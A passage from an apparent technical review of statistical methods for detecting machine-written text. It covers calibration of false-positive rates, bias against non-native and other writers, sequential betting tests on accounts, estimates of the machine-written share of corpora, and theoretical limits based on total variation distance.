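The researchers calibrated on 5,000 human texts from each of four large collections and tested on 2,500 human and 2,500 machine texts. False positive rates stayed within the intended limits. The table shows the share of machine texts that Binoculars caught at a false positive rate of 0.5%. RealDet is the researchers' own collection.

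| Collection | One threshold | Thresholds by length |
|---|---|---|
| M4 | 55% | 63% |
| RAID | 64% | 66% |
| MAGE | 29% | 73% |
| RealDet | 70% | 84% |

The method needs more calibration texts, because each length group must have at least 199 before it can flag anything at the 0.5% level, and at least 999 at the 0.1% level. This requirement may be why the gain disappeared when *NormDetect* tested the method at 0.1% with 3,000 calibration texts, enough for only three groups. The method caught 46.7% of machine texts, compared with 50.5% for a single threshold on the same scores.

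### When some help from AI is allowed

A teacher may let students use AI to correct their grammar but not to write the essay. The null hypothesis is then that the student followed the rules, so purely human essays are the wrong reference. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Watermark in the Classroom*, simulated this case with 8,884 essays by non-native speakers of English and 385 by native speakers. They had two small language models with watermarks edit the essays under seven instructions, ranging from "correct only spelling and grammatical errors" to a request to expand the essay.

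In one simulation, the watermark test returned p-values below 0.05 for 4% of unedited essays, close to the intended 5%, but also for 25.5% of essays in which a model had only corrected the grammar. The test correctly detected that a model had been involved, but a teacher who used the 0.05 threshold would have accused about a quarter of these students even though they had followed the rules.

Xie and colleagues instead rank the new essay's watermark p-value among those of past essays with the permitted kind of editing. At a significance level of 5%, the test flagged around 5% or fewer of the permitted essays on average. When the rules allowed only grammar corrections, 30 past essays were enough to catch nearly all the essays that a model had expanded. The test caught fewer than half of those in which the model had also repaired awkward sentences.

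For small seminars, they average over past assignments instead of pooling all the essays. If $r_k$ is the share of essays from assignment $k$ with a watermark p-value at least as low as the new one, the p-value over $K$ assignments is

$$p = \frac{1 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k}{K+1}$$

This formula requires the assignments to be exchangeable, and the essays within each assignment to be exchangeable too. A teacher needs at least 19 past assignments to reach a p-value of 0.05, no matter how many essays each one produced.

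Permitted editing also brings back a bias against non-native writers that, as Ghosal and colleagues noted, watermark tests otherwise avoid. The model usually makes more corrections to a non-native writer's essay, so the same permitted edit leaves a stronger watermark. The table shows how often the test, run at the 5% level, wrongly flagged non-native writers who had used AI only for grammar.

| Calibration essays | 5 non-native | 15 non-native | 30 non-native |
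|---|---|---|---|
| Non-native essays only | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |
| Together with 385 native essays | 12.7% | 12.7% | 11.8% |
| Together with 385 native essays, reweighted | 6.4% | 8.4% | 6.6% |

The zeros occur because the smallest possible p-value with 15 essays is 1/16, which is too large for the test to ever flag anybody. Reweighting gives more influence to essays whose scores are typical of non-native writers. This removes most of the excess false accusations, but a teacher with 30 suitable essays gets better results by leaving out essays by native writers. The whole approach works only if students use a model that watermarks its text.

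### Several looks at one essay

A teacher may check the first page of an essay, then the whole essay, and then try another detector. Twelve independent checks, each with a 1% false positive rate, would flag 11% of human essays at least once. Mandap and colleagues offer two ways to keep the overall rate at 1%.

The tester can list every permitted check in advance and divide the 1% among them. The tester may then run the checks in any order and stop at any time. If twelve checks share the 1% equally, each has to reach a p-value of 1/1,200, which requires at least 1,199 calibration essays.

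Alternatively, the tester can fix a procedure for choosing the next check, run it in full on every calibration essay, and record each essay's highest score. The tester then ranks the new essay's highest score so far among these maxima. Stopping early can only lower the new essay's maximum, so it never creates a false positive. This method needs only 99 calibration essays. Mandap and colleagues prove both guarantees but report no experiments, so it is unclear how much machine text either method would catch.

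Both guarantees apply to a single essay. In a class of 100 honest students, a false positive rate of 1% gives a 63% chance of at least one false accusation, if the errors are independent.

### A check for every part of a website

A detector can have a low false positive rate across a website and still flag too many people in one section. *NormDetect*, from October 2026, checks each section separately. It used eight kinds of text from RAID as the sections, including news, recipes and Reddit posts, and set each detector's threshold on 3,000 human texts so that 0.1% would score above it. It then ran the detectors on 7,521 other human texts. To pass, a detector needed a 95% upper confidence bound of at most 1% on its false positive rate in every section.

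Their own detector starts from the Binoculars score of a cleaned copy of the text. Cleaning replaces letters from other alphabets that look like Latin ones and deletes invisible characters. Such tricks had reduced the share of machine texts that Binoculars caught from 75.5% to 4.2% or less. A small classifier for each section then adjusts the score:

$$s = (1-\kappa)\,z + \kappa\,h$$

where $z$ is the Binoculars score, $h$ is the classifier's output, both on a common scale, and $\kappa$ is 0.4. The researchers chose this weight on training data, considering only weights that kept the false positive rate at or below 0.5% in every part of those data. They call the method anchored calibration because the Binoculars score holds the classifier's output in check. (It has nothing to do with the anchor dataset of Park, Choi and Jeon.)

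| Detector | Machine texts caught | Human texts flagged, of 7,521 | Highest upper bound in any section |
|---|---|---|---|
| NormDetect | 55.5% | 8 | 0.91% |
| Binoculars on cleaned text | 50.5% | 7 | 0.91% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 60.3% | 21 | 1.44% |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa classifier | 82.8% | 7 | 1.20% |

Fast-DetectGPT caught more machine text than NormDetect only because it also flagged more human text. When NormDetect's threshold was lowered until it flagged 21 human texts, as many as Fast-DetectGPT, the two detectors performed about equally well.

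The DeBERTa classifier is harder to dismiss because it caught far more machine text than NormDetect and flagged one fewer human text. Its bound of 1.20% corresponds to two wrongly flagged reviews out of 521, an observed rate of 0.4%, and is so high mainly because the sample contains fewer reviews than other texts. A better reason for caution is that trained classifiers can fail on unfamiliar human writing, as Dubois and colleagues found when they changed the source of their news articles. NormDetect also has limits, since its advantage over Binoculars disappeared with two of the other pairs of language models used for scoring.

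### Admissions essays from before ChatGPT

Benchmarks are public, so a detector's developers may have trained on them. Private texts written before ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022 are a better test. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) studied 7,462 applications to an American master's program in public policy, submitted between 2020 and 2025 with about five essays each. The 2022 deadline was one day after ChatGPT's release, so the paper treated all essays from 2020 to 2022 as human-written and counted every flag on them as a false positive.

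Two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, labelled each text as human, AI or mixed. The table shows the lowest and highest false positive rates across the three years.

| What counts as a flag | Essays flagged | Applicants with a flagged essay |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero: "AI" with high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |
| Pangram: "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
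| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |

Both detectors have very low false-positive rates if only the strictest label counts. Counting "mixed" labels too raises Pangram's rate for applicants to as much as 11.9%, so a university that investigated every applicant flagged this way would have accused about one honest applicant in eight in 2022. The rates for applicants are at least four times the rates for essays, which suggests that the errors are mostly spread across different people rather than concentrated in a few.

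These rates apply to cleaned text. Isley and colleagues first removed headers, essay questions and formatting marks. Across all six years, this changed the labels of 1,015 essays, 865 of them from AI to something else. Some of those 865 may have been machine-written, but a teacher who pastes in an essay together with its question could still see more false positives than the table shows.

### Non-native writers and other groups

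The best-known evidence of bias comes from Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. They ran seven detectors on 91 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays and 5.2% of the eighth-graders' essays. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, which were more predictable to a language model than the rest. Detectors that treat predictable text as machine-like penalize writers with a small vocabulary.

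The two sets of essays also differ in the writers' ages and in the task, so Liang and colleagues tried changing only the wording. When they had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the average rate at which detectors flagged them fell to 11.8%, even though a machine had edited them. When they had it simplify the vocabulary of the eighth-graders' essays, the rate for those rose to 56.7%. This result is less informative because ChatGPT had rewritten the essays, so the flags were not clearly wrong.

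Isley and colleagues found no sign of this bias in 2026, either for international applicants or for those who took an English test. Their data rule out a gap close to the size of the one from 2023. About half of the applicants came from institutions abroad, so even if they accounted for all of GPTZero's average rate of 0.8%, their own rate would be only about 1.6%. A smaller gap remains possible, because the 0.8% amounts to only about 30 people, too few to reliably detect even a twofold difference between groups.

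Other detectors still show the bias. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a comparison of sixteen systems by Stowe and colleagues (2026), in which essays by learners of English were labeled machine-generated more often. It also cites an audit by Jabarian and Imas (2025), which found that open detectors flagged up to 78% of human text and that only one commercial system still worked with false positives capped at 0.5%. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) argues that the bias persists because trained detectors, like those based on token probabilities, largely pick up how typical a text is.

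A paired design can separate a writer's style from the subject. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, used 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native writers, each paired with a version edited by a native speaker. The manuscripts came from Wordvice, an editing company that employs one of the researchers. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the false positive rates of 13 detectors ranged from 0.0% for Binoculars to 100% for a simple statistic based on token ranks. Editing by a native speaker raised Fast-DetectGPT's rate from 25.2% to 31.6% but lowered the rate of MAGE, a classifier, from 16.7% to 7.6%.

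More native-sounding English therefore lowers the false-positive rate of some detectors and raises that of others. The study has no manuscripts by native writers, so it does not measure a gap between native and non-native writers. Its highest false-positive rates also reflect default thresholds that do not suit academic prose. Conformal calibration on similar manuscripts would bring all 13 detectors down to the intended rate, though some might then catch very little machine-generated text.

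Researchers have begun to look beyond language background. The *BAID* benchmark (2025) covers seven kinds of bias, including age, dialect and political leaning. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) compared nearly 60,000 Reddit posts from autism forums and general forums. OpenAI's 2019 detector for GPT-2 flagged 1.9% of the posts from autism forums and 1.5% of those from general forums. When they cut longer posts to 300 words to remove differences in length, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%. The gap is statistically significant but small, and results from such an old detector are weak evidence about current ones.

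A tester can protect a group from false accusations by calibrating on that group's texts alone. This requires enough texts from the group and permission to use the personal information that defines it, as Mandap and colleagues point out, and a teacher may have neither.

### How many flags are wrong

Even an accurate false positive rate does not tell a teacher how many of the flagged students are innocent. That also depends on the base rate, the share of all texts that are machine-written. Suppose a detector catches 90% of machine texts and flags 1% of human ones. Out of 1,000 texts, it flags the following:

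| Base rate | Machine texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 90 of 100 | 9 of 900 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 9 of 10 | 9.9 of 990 | 52% |

In general, with base rate $\pi$, false positive rate $\alpha$ and power $\beta$, the share of wrong flags is

$$\frac{\alpha(1-\pi)}{\alpha(1-\pi)+\beta\pi}$$

When machine text is rare, a low false positive rate matters more than high power. If 1 in 100 texts is machine-generated, a detector that catches 55.5% of machine texts and flags only 0.1% of human ones, roughly NormDetect's performance, would be wrong in 15% of its flags instead of 52%.

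This is why a p-value is not the probability that a text is human. Every flagged text in the table has a p-value of at most 0.01, but 9% of them are human in one row and 52% in the other.

A p-value close to the threshold is even weaker evidence than the table suggests. Suppose raising the significance level from 1% to 2% increases the share of machine texts caught from 90% to 92%. If 1 in 10 texts is machine-generated, then out of 1,000 texts, an average of 2 machine texts and 9 human ones will have p-values between 0.01 and 0.02, so about 82% of the texts in that range are human.

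Testing only suspicious essays raises the base rate if the suspicion has an independent basis, such as an invented reference. It helps much less if the teacher just thinks the prose sounds mechanical, because the detector may be responding to the same quality. Human essays that sound mechanical are also not exchangeable with ordinary calibration essays, so the false positive rate among them may be much higher than intended.

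The base rate is usually unknown, but the share of flags that are wrong cannot exceed the false positive rate divided by the share of all texts that the detector flags. GPTZero labelled 29.4% of the 2025 admissions essays as AI with high confidence. If its false positive rate was still at most 0.3%, no more than about 1% of those flags were wrong. At the same threshold, it flagged 0.1% of the 2020 essays, all of them wrongly.

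## Testing a source from many texts

The false positive rates given so far apply to a single test on a number of texts fixed in advance. A moderator watching an account cannot set that number, because new reviews keep arriving and the moderator wants to test again after each one.

### Why repeated checks inflate false positives

The simplest rule is to flag an account as soon as a detector flags any of its texts. If the detector is right about a share $\delta$ of human texts and its errors are independent, the probability of wrongly flagging a human account within $T$ texts is $1-\delta^T$. At $\delta = 0.999$, this is 39% after 500 texts.

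Pooling the texts slows the accumulation of false positives but doesn't stop it. Suppose the moderator averages the scores of all reviews so far and runs an ordinary two-sided test at the 0.05 level after each new one. The tests overlap heavily, so their errors are not independent, but each test is still another chance to cross the threshold. The chance of at least one false positive is 5% after one test, about 19% after ten, 37% after a hundred and 53% after a thousand, and it approaches 100% if the moderator never stops. Conformal p-values have the same limitation.

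A tester who checks one essay a few times can divide the significance level among the checks. Testing an account that posts for years would require smaller and smaller levels, and the test would gradually lose power.

### Testing by betting

Chen and Wang (2024), in *Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting*, replace the p-value with the winnings from an imaginary game. The moderator starts with a wealth of 1. In each round, the moderator places a bet, then draws a text $x_t$ from a pool of human texts and compares its detector score $\phi(x_t)$ with the score $\phi(y_t)$ of the source's newest text. The wealth becomes

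$$W_t = W_{t-1}\,(1-\theta_t g_t), \qquad g_t = \phi(x_t)-\phi(y_t)$$

where $\theta_t$ is the stake. If higher scores are more machine-like, a positive stake is a bet that the source's text will score higher than the human one.

In the simplest version of the game, the moderator records only which text scored higher, so $g_t$ is −1 or +1. With a stake of 0.44, the wealth is multiplied by 1.44 when the source's text scores higher and by 0.56 when it does not. If the source writes like the people in the pool, both outcomes are equally likely and the average factor is (1.44 + 0.56)/2 = 1. The expected wealth therefore stays at 1 however long the game lasts.

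This is why the wealth rarely grows large under the null hypothesis. Suppose the probability of ever reaching 20 were more than 5%. A player who stopped at 20 would then have an expected wealth of more than 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is impossible in a fair game without debts. In general, by Ville's inequality of 1939,

$$\Pr(W_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } t) \le \alpha$$

The moderator therefore rejects the null hypothesis as soon as the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for a significance level of 0.05. The chance of a false rejection is at most 5% across all the checks combined, so the moderator can check the wealth after every text and stop at any time.

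Suppose a machine runs the account and its texts score higher 72% of the time. The logarithm of the wealth then grows by an average of 0.72 ln 1.44 + 0.28 ln 0.56 = 0.1 per text. Reaching a wealth of 20 requires a total of ln 20, or 3.0, which takes about 30 texts, with a standard deviation of roughly 23. A level of 0.001 is fifty times stricter and requires a wealth of 1,000, which takes about 69 texts, a little more than twice as many.

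The best stake depends on the source. With a stake of 0.1, the same account takes about 77 texts. With a stake of 0.9, the wealth shrinks even though the moderator wins most rounds, because each loss takes 90% of it. The best stake here is 0.44, and its growth rate equals the KL divergence between a 72:28 coin and a fair one. Su, Wang and Zhao (2026), in *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes*, use the same kind of game for watermarks and note that KL divergence caps the growth rate. For the watermarks they study, the cap at each token is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, so a token the model was certain to choose provides no evidence.

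Since the moderator does not know the best stake, Chen and Wang's algorithm starts with a stake of zero and adjusts it after each text, in the direction that would have won more in that round. It must set the stake before receiving the next text, or the game would no longer be fair. It also needs an upper bound $d$ on the difference between two scores, because it caps the stake at $1/(2d)$ so that the moderator can lose at most half the wealth in any round.

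If the moderator has a deadline, the algorithm ends by drawing a random number $Z$ between 0 and 1, and it flags the account if the final wealth is at least $Z/\alpha$. At a level of 0.05, an account with a final wealth of 10 has a 50% chance of being flagged. The overall false positive rate stays at or below 5%, but it would be hard to justify a verdict that depends on a random draw to the account's owner.

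### An honest writer with an unusual style

A betting test can still wrongly flag a human source that differs from the reference sample. If a person's reviews score higher than those in the pool 55% of the time, the wealth under the best stake grows by about 0.5% per text and reaches 20 after about 600 reviews. Ville's inequality does not limit the chance of this error, because the null hypothesis of equal average scores is false for this person.

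Chen and Wang therefore widen the null hypothesis to allow a difference of up to $\epsilon$ between the averages. In the simplified game, the moderator could allow human sources to score higher as much as 60% of the time by setting the bets to add 20% to the wealth on each win and subtract 30% on each loss. The wealth then cannot grow on average for the person who scores higher 55% of the time, but detecting the machine that scores higher 72% of the time takes about 95 texts instead of 30.

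Their algorithm plays two games at once, one for each direction, and rejects when the wealth in either game reaches $2/\alpha$. It would also declare a source a machine if its texts looked much *less* machine-like than the pool. A moderator who wants only to catch machines could drop the game that tests for this.

### How many texts it took

For their main experiment, Chen and Wang collected 500 articles from the official website of the 2024 Paris Olympics. They had three Google models, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2, write fake counterparts from the first 30 tokens of each. The pool of human texts was 500 articles from XSum, a collection of BBC news. They tried ten detector scores and ran each test 1,000 times, stopping each run after 500 texts if the test had not rejected the null hypothesis.

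In one version, the algorithm used the true bound on the scores and an $\epsilon$ equal to the actual difference between the two human collections. The false positive rate stayed below the chosen level for all ten scores, at every level from 0.005 to 0.1. With the best scores, including Fast-DetectGPT's, the algorithm identified the machine sources after about 100 texts on average.

A moderator would not know these values, so in the second version the algorithm estimated them from a few early texts. With most scores that used the language model GPT-Neo, false positives stayed under control and detection took about 300 texts. With some other scores, the false positive rate exceeded the intended level. For DetectGPT's score with the model Gemma-2B, the two human collections differed by about 0.35, while the estimated $\epsilon$ averaged only about 0.27. The test therefore often detected a real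 difference between the Olympic articles and BBC news but wrongly attributed it to machine writing.

The test was also faster when the pool came from the same domain as the source. In another experiment with GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4, the test needed about 40 texts with Fast-DetectGPT's score when the domains matched and about 80 when they did not. These models are old, so the numbers may not hold for current ones.

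Chen and Wang also compared their method with permutation tests on successive batches. With batches of 25, the permutation tests usually detected the machine sources in the first batch but gave too many false positives, even with a correction for repeated testing. The comparison is a little unfair because the permutation tests were for exact equality of distributions, and the two human collections are not equal.

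### Betting on a classifier's labels

In *Classifier-Based Nonparametric Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (March 2026), Hsu and Shekhar proposed a test that bets on labels instead of scores. The tester first trains a classifier on a fixed collection of labelled examples, such as texts by people and by several language models. Before the classifier labels each new text from the source, the tester bets that the label will be the most common one so far rather than "human". If "human" has been the most common label, the tester does not bet in that round.

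This removes the need to guess a bound on the scores, because each round can only be a win, a loss or a draw. The tester also does not have to choose a stake, because the test averages the wealth over all stakes between 0 and 1. If the classifier labels 72% of a source's texts as machine-written, the averaging raises the expected number of texts needed from about 30 to about 40.

The classifier can be quite poor. It only has to give each kind of text its correct label more often than any other label. In one of Hsu and Shekhar's simulations with three classes, the classifier recognised the null class just 48% of the time, which was enough because each wrong label was much rarer. If $\Delta$ is the probability of the correct label minus that of the label "human" for a machine source, the expected number of texts is at most of the order of

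$$\frac{\ln(1/(\alpha\Delta))}{\Delta^2}$$

so halving the gap roughly quadruples the texts required. The most common label also converges to the true source, so the test can eventually say which of the known models is writing.

With only two labels, the null hypothesis is in effect that the classifier labels at least half of the source's texts as human. The false positive guarantee therefore still covers an honest but unusual writer whose reviews the classifier labels as machine-written 40% of the time. At 55%, though, the test is certain to flag that writer eventually. Hsu and Shekhar prove that the guarantee survives moderate differences between the training and test data, but only if the correct label remains the most common one. They name machine-text detection as a motivation, but their experiments use simulated data and photographs, so the test's performance on text is unknown.

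### Sources that mix human and machine text

Many accounts are partly human. If a share of the texts comes from the machine that wins 72% of rounds, and the rest from a person who wins 50%, the evidence grows roughly with the square of that share:

| Share of machine texts | Rounds won | Texts needed at the 0.05 level, best stake |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 72% | 30 |
| 50% | 61% | about 120 |
| 25% | 55.5% | about 490 |

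The result in the last row is almost the same as that of the honest writer who wins 55% of rounds, so a test on average scores cannot distinguish an unusual person from an ordinary person who uses a model for a quarter of their reviews.

Chen and Wang tested a source containing 200 human texts and 300 by PaLM 2, with the null hypothesis that all 500 were human. Nearly all their scores worked well, although PaLM 2 was the easiest of the three models to detect. The test on labels is less suitable for mixed sources. With an accurate classifier, an account with 30% machine text would get mostly human labels, and the test would probably never flag it.

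An account may also switch from human to machine, for instance when its owner sells it. With a constant stake of 0.44, a hundred human reviews would typically shrink the wealth so much that it would take over a hundred machine reviews to return to 1. Hsu and Shekhar solve this by starting a new game at every text and raising an alarm when the wealth in any game reaches $1/\alpha$. With endless new games a false alarm will eventually occur, so the guarantee is instead about the average wait for one, which they prove is at least $1/\alpha$ texts. That is only 20 texts at a level of 0.05, so a moderator who wants an average wait of at least 10,000 texts has to set the level at 0.0001.

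### Estimating the machine-written share

For a mixed corpus, it is often more useful to ask how much of the text is machine-written. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) developed the best-known method for estimating this in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* and applied it to peer reviews, researchers' assessments of each other's papers. They used reviews from before ChatGPT as the human reference. To create the machine reference, they had a language model review the same papers using the same instructions.

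From each reference they estimated how often every adjective occurs. If $p(t)$ is the probability that a human sentence contains adjective $t$, the probability of the adjectives in a sentence $x$ is

$$P(x) = \prod_{t\in x}p(t)\prod_{t\notin x}(1-p(t))$$

and $Q(x)$ is the same for machine text. The estimated share is the value of $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_i \ln\bigl[(1-\pi)P(x_i)+\pi Q(x_i)\bigr]$$

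over all sentences in the corpus. Liang and colleagues checked the method on artificial mixtures with known shares. They chose adjectives because these gave more stable results than adverbs, verbs or nouns.

They estimated that models had written or substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews for four AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. The estimate was 10.6% of sentences for ICLR 2024 and 16.9% for EMNLP 2023. In the ICLR reviews, the word "meticulous" was 34.7 times as common as before. Reviews for the Nature family of journals showed no significant sign of ChatGPT. The estimated share was higher in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline, and in reviews by people who reported low confidence or did not reply to the authors.

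The newer figures from He, Govindan and colleagues (20.9% of websites in 2026) and from Isley and colleagues (29.4% of admissions essays in 2025) are instead the shares of items that a detector flagged. A tester can correct such a share for the detector's errors. If GPTZero caught 90% of machine-written essays and wrongly flagged 0.3% of human ones, the true share of machine-written essays would be (29.4 − 0.3)/(90 − 0.3), or about 32%. These numbers don't form a trend because they cover different kinds of text and use different definitions of machine writing.

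### When the human reference is wrong

The same correction works for a single word list and shows how much depends on the human reference. Suppose 50% of human sentences and 60% of machine sentences contain a listed word, and 52% of the sentences in a corpus do. The estimated share is

$$\pi = \frac{52-50}{60-50} = 20\%$$

If people in this field actually use listed words in 51% of their sentences, the share is (52 − 51)/(60 − 51), or 11%. If they use them in 52%, the share is zero. An error of one or two percentage points in the reference can therefore halve the estimate or account for all of it. With a million independent sentences, the estimate's standard error from sampling would be only half a percentage point, so it would look precise despite the error in the reference.

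More distinctive words make the estimate less sensitive to the human rate. If a word occurs in 0.1% of human sentences and 6% of machine sentences, doubling the human rate to 0.2% lowers an estimate of 20% to about 18.6%.

Wu and Yao (2026), in *AI evaluation may bias perceptions*, measured this error on real papers. They had GPT-4o-mini rephrase abstracts published in 2020 from 234 combinations of country and field, and used the originals and the rephrased versions as references. They then ran Liang and colleagues' estimator on papers from 2021, before ChatGPT, when the true share should have been near zero. With one pooled reference for all groups, the average estimate was 4.4%. It was below 1% in mathematics and physics, but 17% in economics and management and in the arts, humanities and education. The average was about 9% for the United States and at most about 1% for Russia.

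Using a separate reference for each group reduced the standard deviation across groups from 5.2 to 1.6 percentage points, but the average stayed at 4% to 5%. Wu and Yao attribute this remaining average to chance overlap with the machine vocabulary. The effect of chance should shrink with thousands of abstracts per group, so part of the average probably comes from the method's simplifications, such as treating the words in a sentence as independent.

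An estimate for recent papers therefore needs a baseline from before ChatGPT. In the one-list model, if the estimator gives 17% for purely human text and 30% for new papers, the corrected share is (30 − 17)/(100 − 17), or about 16%. This correction still assumes that people's own writing has not changed since the baseline period.

For papers from 2025, Wu and Yao found that the pooled reference overestimates AI use in English-speaking countries and in economics, psychology and computer science. It underestimates it in Russia, Brazil and Japan, and in mathematics and physics. These errors are relative to the average across groups, which their measure subtracts, so they do not show whether the pooled reference makes the worldwide figure too high or too low.

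### From a corpus to one author

An estimate that 10.6% of sentences are machine-generated could mean that about one reviewer in ten had a model write everything, or that every reviewer had a model rewrite about a tenth of their sentences. The estimator cannot distinguish these cases because it treats sentences as independent draws and does not use information about which review each came from.

Some researchers nevertheless apply it to individual documents. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026) uses Liang and colleagues' model to decide which reviews had help from a language model. A single review has few sentences, which makes the estimate imprecise. In the one-list example, the estimated share has a standard error of 5 percentage points for 10,000 sentences, but about 130 points for a review with 15. Using many adjectives reduces the error, but a share estimated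 from a few sentences is still far less certain than one for a whole conference.

Single words are not much safer. In a corpus with a machine share of 20%, a sentence with a listed word has a 23% chance of being machine-written (0.2 × 0.6/0.52), barely above the 20% for the corpus as a whole. For the distinctive word, which appears in 6% of machine sentences and 0.1% of human ones, the chance is 94%. But the 0.1% is an average over all human authors. For an author who uses the word in 3% of their own sentences, the probability falls to 33%, even if that author is as likely as anyone else to use a model.

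## How much indirect evidence can show

A detector may fail because it is poorly designed, or because human and machine texts are too alike for any detector to tell apart. Total variation distance (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, limits how well any detector can perform.

### A ceiling for one text

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, used TV to limit the AUROC of every possible detector.

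Take any detector and any threshold. The texts that score above the threshold form a set, and by the definition of TV, a machine text falls into this set at most TV more often than a human text does. If the false positive rate is $\alpha$, then

$$\text{power} \le \min(\alpha + \mathrm{TV},\ 1)$$

As the tester lowers the threshold, $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1, and the area under the curve of power against $\alpha$ is the AUROC. The curve can't go above a line that starts at height TV, climbs at 45 degrees and levels off at 1 when $\alpha$ reaches $1-\mathrm{TV}$. The area above this line is a right triangle whose two short sides have length $1-\mathrm{TV}$. Therefore

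$$\mathrm{AUROC} \le 1 - \frac{(1-\mathrm{TV})^2}{2} = \frac12 + \mathrm{TV} - \frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}$$

With a TV of 0.1, a detector's AUROC can be at most 0.595, not much better than a coin toss. An AUROC above 0.9 requires a TV of at least 0.55. The limit on power is more informative for a tester who wants few false accusations. With a TV of 0.1 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, no detector can catch more than 10.1% of machine texts.

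Most pairs of distributions do not reach the ceiling. In the earlier example with counts of listed words, $P = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$ and $Q = (0.4, 0.3, 0.3)$ have a TV of 0.1, but the best possible AUROC is 0.565, below the ceiling of 0.595. Sadasivan and colleagues construct a pair that does reach it, in which 10% of the machine's texts are ones no person would write. A detector could flag exactly those texts and no human text, so even an AUROC of 0.595 can be useful.

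### How large the gap is

The bound does not determine how large TV is for real models and writers. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that TV shrinks as models improve, and support this with two experiments. They trained small networks of different sizes on artificial three-token sequences, for which they could calculate TV exactly. They also compared text by four sizes of GPT-2 with web text, after sorting all tokens into five groups to make the distributions easier to estimate. In both experiments, larger models had a smaller TV.

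Sorting tokens into groups can only lower the true TV, so the full texts may be much easier to tell apart than these estimates suggest. GPT-2 was also trained only to imitate web text. Companies train current chatbots further to follow instructions and please users, which can move their style away from ordinary human writing.

A working detector gives a lower limit on TV, because TV is at least the detector's power minus its false positive rate. Three studies from 2026 give very different limits:

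- *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tried GPTZero and Pangram on 200 human texts and on 200 texts by GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Neither made an error. Allowing for chance, TV was at least about 0.96 for these simply prompted texts.
- *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) had language models rewrite scientific abstracts. Pangram flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts, but it missed 26.5% of the rewritten ones in the social sciences and 45.2% in the health sciences. TV was therefore at least about 0.73 and 0.55.
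- *SnapJudge* (2026), which presents a detector for mathematical writing, set the false positive rate at 0.005%. The detector caught 27.4% of proofs by GPT-6 Astra and, after retraining with some text from new models, 64.5%. The lower limit on TV thus rose from 0.27 to 0.64, although the gap itself had not changed.

The evidence on whether newer models are harder to detect is mixed. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) used language models as detectors, and their average accuracy was lowest on text by Claude Opus 4.7 (72.8%) and highest on text by the older Llama 3.3 (80%). In *LLMTrace* (2025), one detector was better at detecting text from more recent models, but the researchers think this is because its training data contained few texts by older ones. Detectors are also improving. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) reports that the best general-purpose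 models now match trained detectors, with false positive rates near zero on 9,687 human documents.

The TV between human and machine text depends on the length of the text, the prompt, the model and the group of writers. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that the human distribution $H$ could be one person's writing, and the machine distribution $M$ could be the output of a model trained to imitate that person.

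Strictly speaking, TV is almost always close to 1, because computers do not make truly random choices. A program that starts from a 128-bit random seed can give at most $2^{128}$ answers to a prompt, and a person is extremely unlikely to write any of the longer ones word for word. Sadasivan and colleagues reply to this objection that a detector without the seed could not use this fact in reasonable computing time. They prove that with a good random number generator, the ceiling for practical detectors rises by only a negligible amount.

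### Adding up many texts

The ceiling applies to a single observation. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues reply in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023; ICML 2024) that a tester can often collect more texts from the same source.

Let $\delta$ be the TV for one text, and let $A$ be a set of texts that the machine produces with probability $p+\delta$ and people with probability $p$. The tester collects $n$ independent texts, counts how many are in $A$, and calls the source a machine if their share is above $p+\delta/2$. An error then requires the share to miss its expected value by at least $\delta/2$. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of independent observations, the probability of this is at most

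$$\exp\left(-2n\left(\tfrac{\delta}{2}\right)^2\right) = \exp\left(-\tfrac{n\delta^2}{2}\right)$$

for a human source and also for a machine source. The test's power minus its false positive rate is therefore at least 1 minus twice this amount, and the TV between two sets of $n$ texts is at least as large as that difference:

$$\mathrm{TV}_n \ge 1 - 2\exp\left(-\tfrac{n\,\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}\right)$$

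If the TV for one text is 0.1, $\mathrm{TV}_n$ reaches 0.8 when $\exp(-n/200)$ falls to 0.1, at $n = 200\ln 10$, or about 460 texts.

Many pairs of distributions need far fewer texts. In the example with listed words, about 105 sentences are enough. With a TV of 0.1, at least 16 texts are always needed for $\mathrm{TV}_n$ to exceed 0.8. Two such distributions overlap by 90%, so the overlap between $n$ texts from each is at least $0.9^n$, and $\mathrm{TV}_n$ is at most $1-0.9^n$, which stays below 0.8 through $n = 15$.

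| TV for one text | Highest possible AUROC for one text | Fewest texts that could give a TV of 0.8 | Texts that always suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 3 | 19 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 8 | 116 |
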